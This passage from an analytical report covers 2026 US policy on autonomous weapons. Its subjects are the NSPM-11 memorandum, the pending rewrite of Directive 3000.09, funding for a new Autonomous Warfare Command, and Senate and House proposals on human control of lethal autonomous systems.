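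The White House then made the government's position general in its memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11. It told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on or materially alter it without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring took these to be companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

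### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner that week, *Trump's AI mandate*, urged the department to use the update to build human control into its weapons. As of 5 December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

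An unpublished version could exist, because the memorandum does not require publication and orders a classified annex by the same date. But both earlier versions were public, and it would be odd to keep secret a directive that tells thousands of officers and contractors what they may build.

The president's instructions reveal little about what a new version would contain. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", which does not settle whether anyone approves each target. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as allowing people to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That describes a human on the loop. If the Pentagon applied this definition strictly to weapons, a drone with no radio would fail it, though such a drone could pass review under the 2023 text.

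The stated reasons for this change include adversaries' conduct, as Work had foreseen. The memorandum opens by blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It then accuses competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Among the official justifications for the changes of 2023 to 2026, this accusation comes closest to the idea that a less scrupulous rival forces a rethink.

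It still falls short of Work's condition. The White House did not claim that competitors had gained anything by neglecting oversight, and it gave no evidence that they had neglected it. Nor did it conclude that the United States should do the same, since it promised to speed up "in line with American values". It argued that paperwork had held America back while rivals kept moving, and that the remedy was less paperwork. In this document, speed mostly means how quickly the government can buy and install software. Kendall's argument about the seconds lost to human approval is absent, apart from a passing reference to "time-sensitive" missions.

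Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any new policy had to take account of what adversaries were doing, because the United States would have to respond to their new capabilities. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, saw adversaries as a reason for caution. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians, so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases. The enemy could do this without having autonomous weapons of its own. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him.

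Programmes do not always follow the existing rules, and a stricter directive would change little for those that ignore the current one. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported that the Pentagon was building weapons and other projects that did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. Officials themselves said so, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects surveyed included weapons with target recognition, and the directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to meet the department's AI principles.

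### Money and a new command

The largest changes of 2026 were in budgets and organisation. The administration requested roughly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 240 times the group's previous budget. According to Liang, the same year's request would cut the budget of the Pentagon's office for operational testing by two-thirds. That office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. If Congress accepts both requests, far more weapons will need testing, and the office that checks the tests will have a third of its previous budget.

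On 29 June Hegseth also put drone buying under one manager who reports directly to senior leadership. The Department of War's order, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), lists earlier presidential orders on drone production, airspace and faster procurement as background. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the post covers both offensive and defensive systems.

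On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants in place by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his reasons were cost and adaptation. He said Ukraine's lesson was "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and he wanted soldiers, engineers and businesses to improve weapons together in quick cycles. He named the preparatory team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows beat French knights in expensive armour. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own branch of the command.

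The project's leaders set deadlines in a memo of 30 November. By 4 December they were to send instructions to the armed forces and order the services to create career paths for robotics. They must consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and the Pentagon must send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), includes providing "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which compares what a weapon costs with what the enemy spends to stop it or loses to it.

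Despite the command's name, its mission does not require weapons that choose their own targets. A cheap drone that destroys a tank is a good trade even if a human pilots it. Staffing is a reason to want autonomy, though, because a force with hundreds of thousands of drones will not have a pilot for each. The directive could also slow the command down. Hegseth wants weapons that change every few weeks, but three senior officials must review an autonomous weapon again after any substantial change to its algorithms or targets. If the rewrite loosens anything, this requirement is a likely candidate, and the reason would be the pace of engineering, regardless of what Russia and China do.

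### What Congress has proposed

Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains a section on the notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, so a deputy secretary who waives the review can no longer count on keeping the waiver inside the Pentagon. The section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises it in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

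The bills for fiscal year 2027 go much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, and Liang describes it as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while imposing a regulatory framework on them. It would write the judgement standard and the senior review into law, require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and create a record of failures and near misses. Weapons would have to allow supervision, let people intervene in or end an attack, send adequate monitoring data to those in control, and record the basis for each target selection. The bill would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

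Some of these requirements may be stricter than the directive. A weapon like the Harpy, which nobody watches after launch, can pass the senior review if its time and area limits are sound, but it could not easily send monitoring data to a controller while an enemy is jamming it. If courts and officials read the Senate wording literally, American law would come close to requiring a human on the loop. An enemy who used unsupervised weapons would then be breaking a limit that the United States itself had. But the wording could also be read more loosely, so that a timer that shuts the weapon down counts as a way to end the attack and data sent before jamming starts counts as monitoring. The defence department would be the first to interpret the wording.

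Most of this text came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang attributes the interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would only require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. NSPM-11, issued the same day, contained a similar order.

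Both chambers must agree on one text before any of this becomes law, and they had not finished the defence bill by the start of December. They differ on how much to trust the department, so negotiators could easily cut back the detailed Senate rules.

The same bill also covers the new command. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes its version as "permitting" a command for robotic and autonomous systems, while Liang describes it as requiring one. According to Vincent, the November memo states that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could therefore build much of the command without Congress. If the rules on human judgement are also dropped from the bill, the Pentagon will keep the power to rewrite them, and under NSPM-11 it must consider doing so every year.
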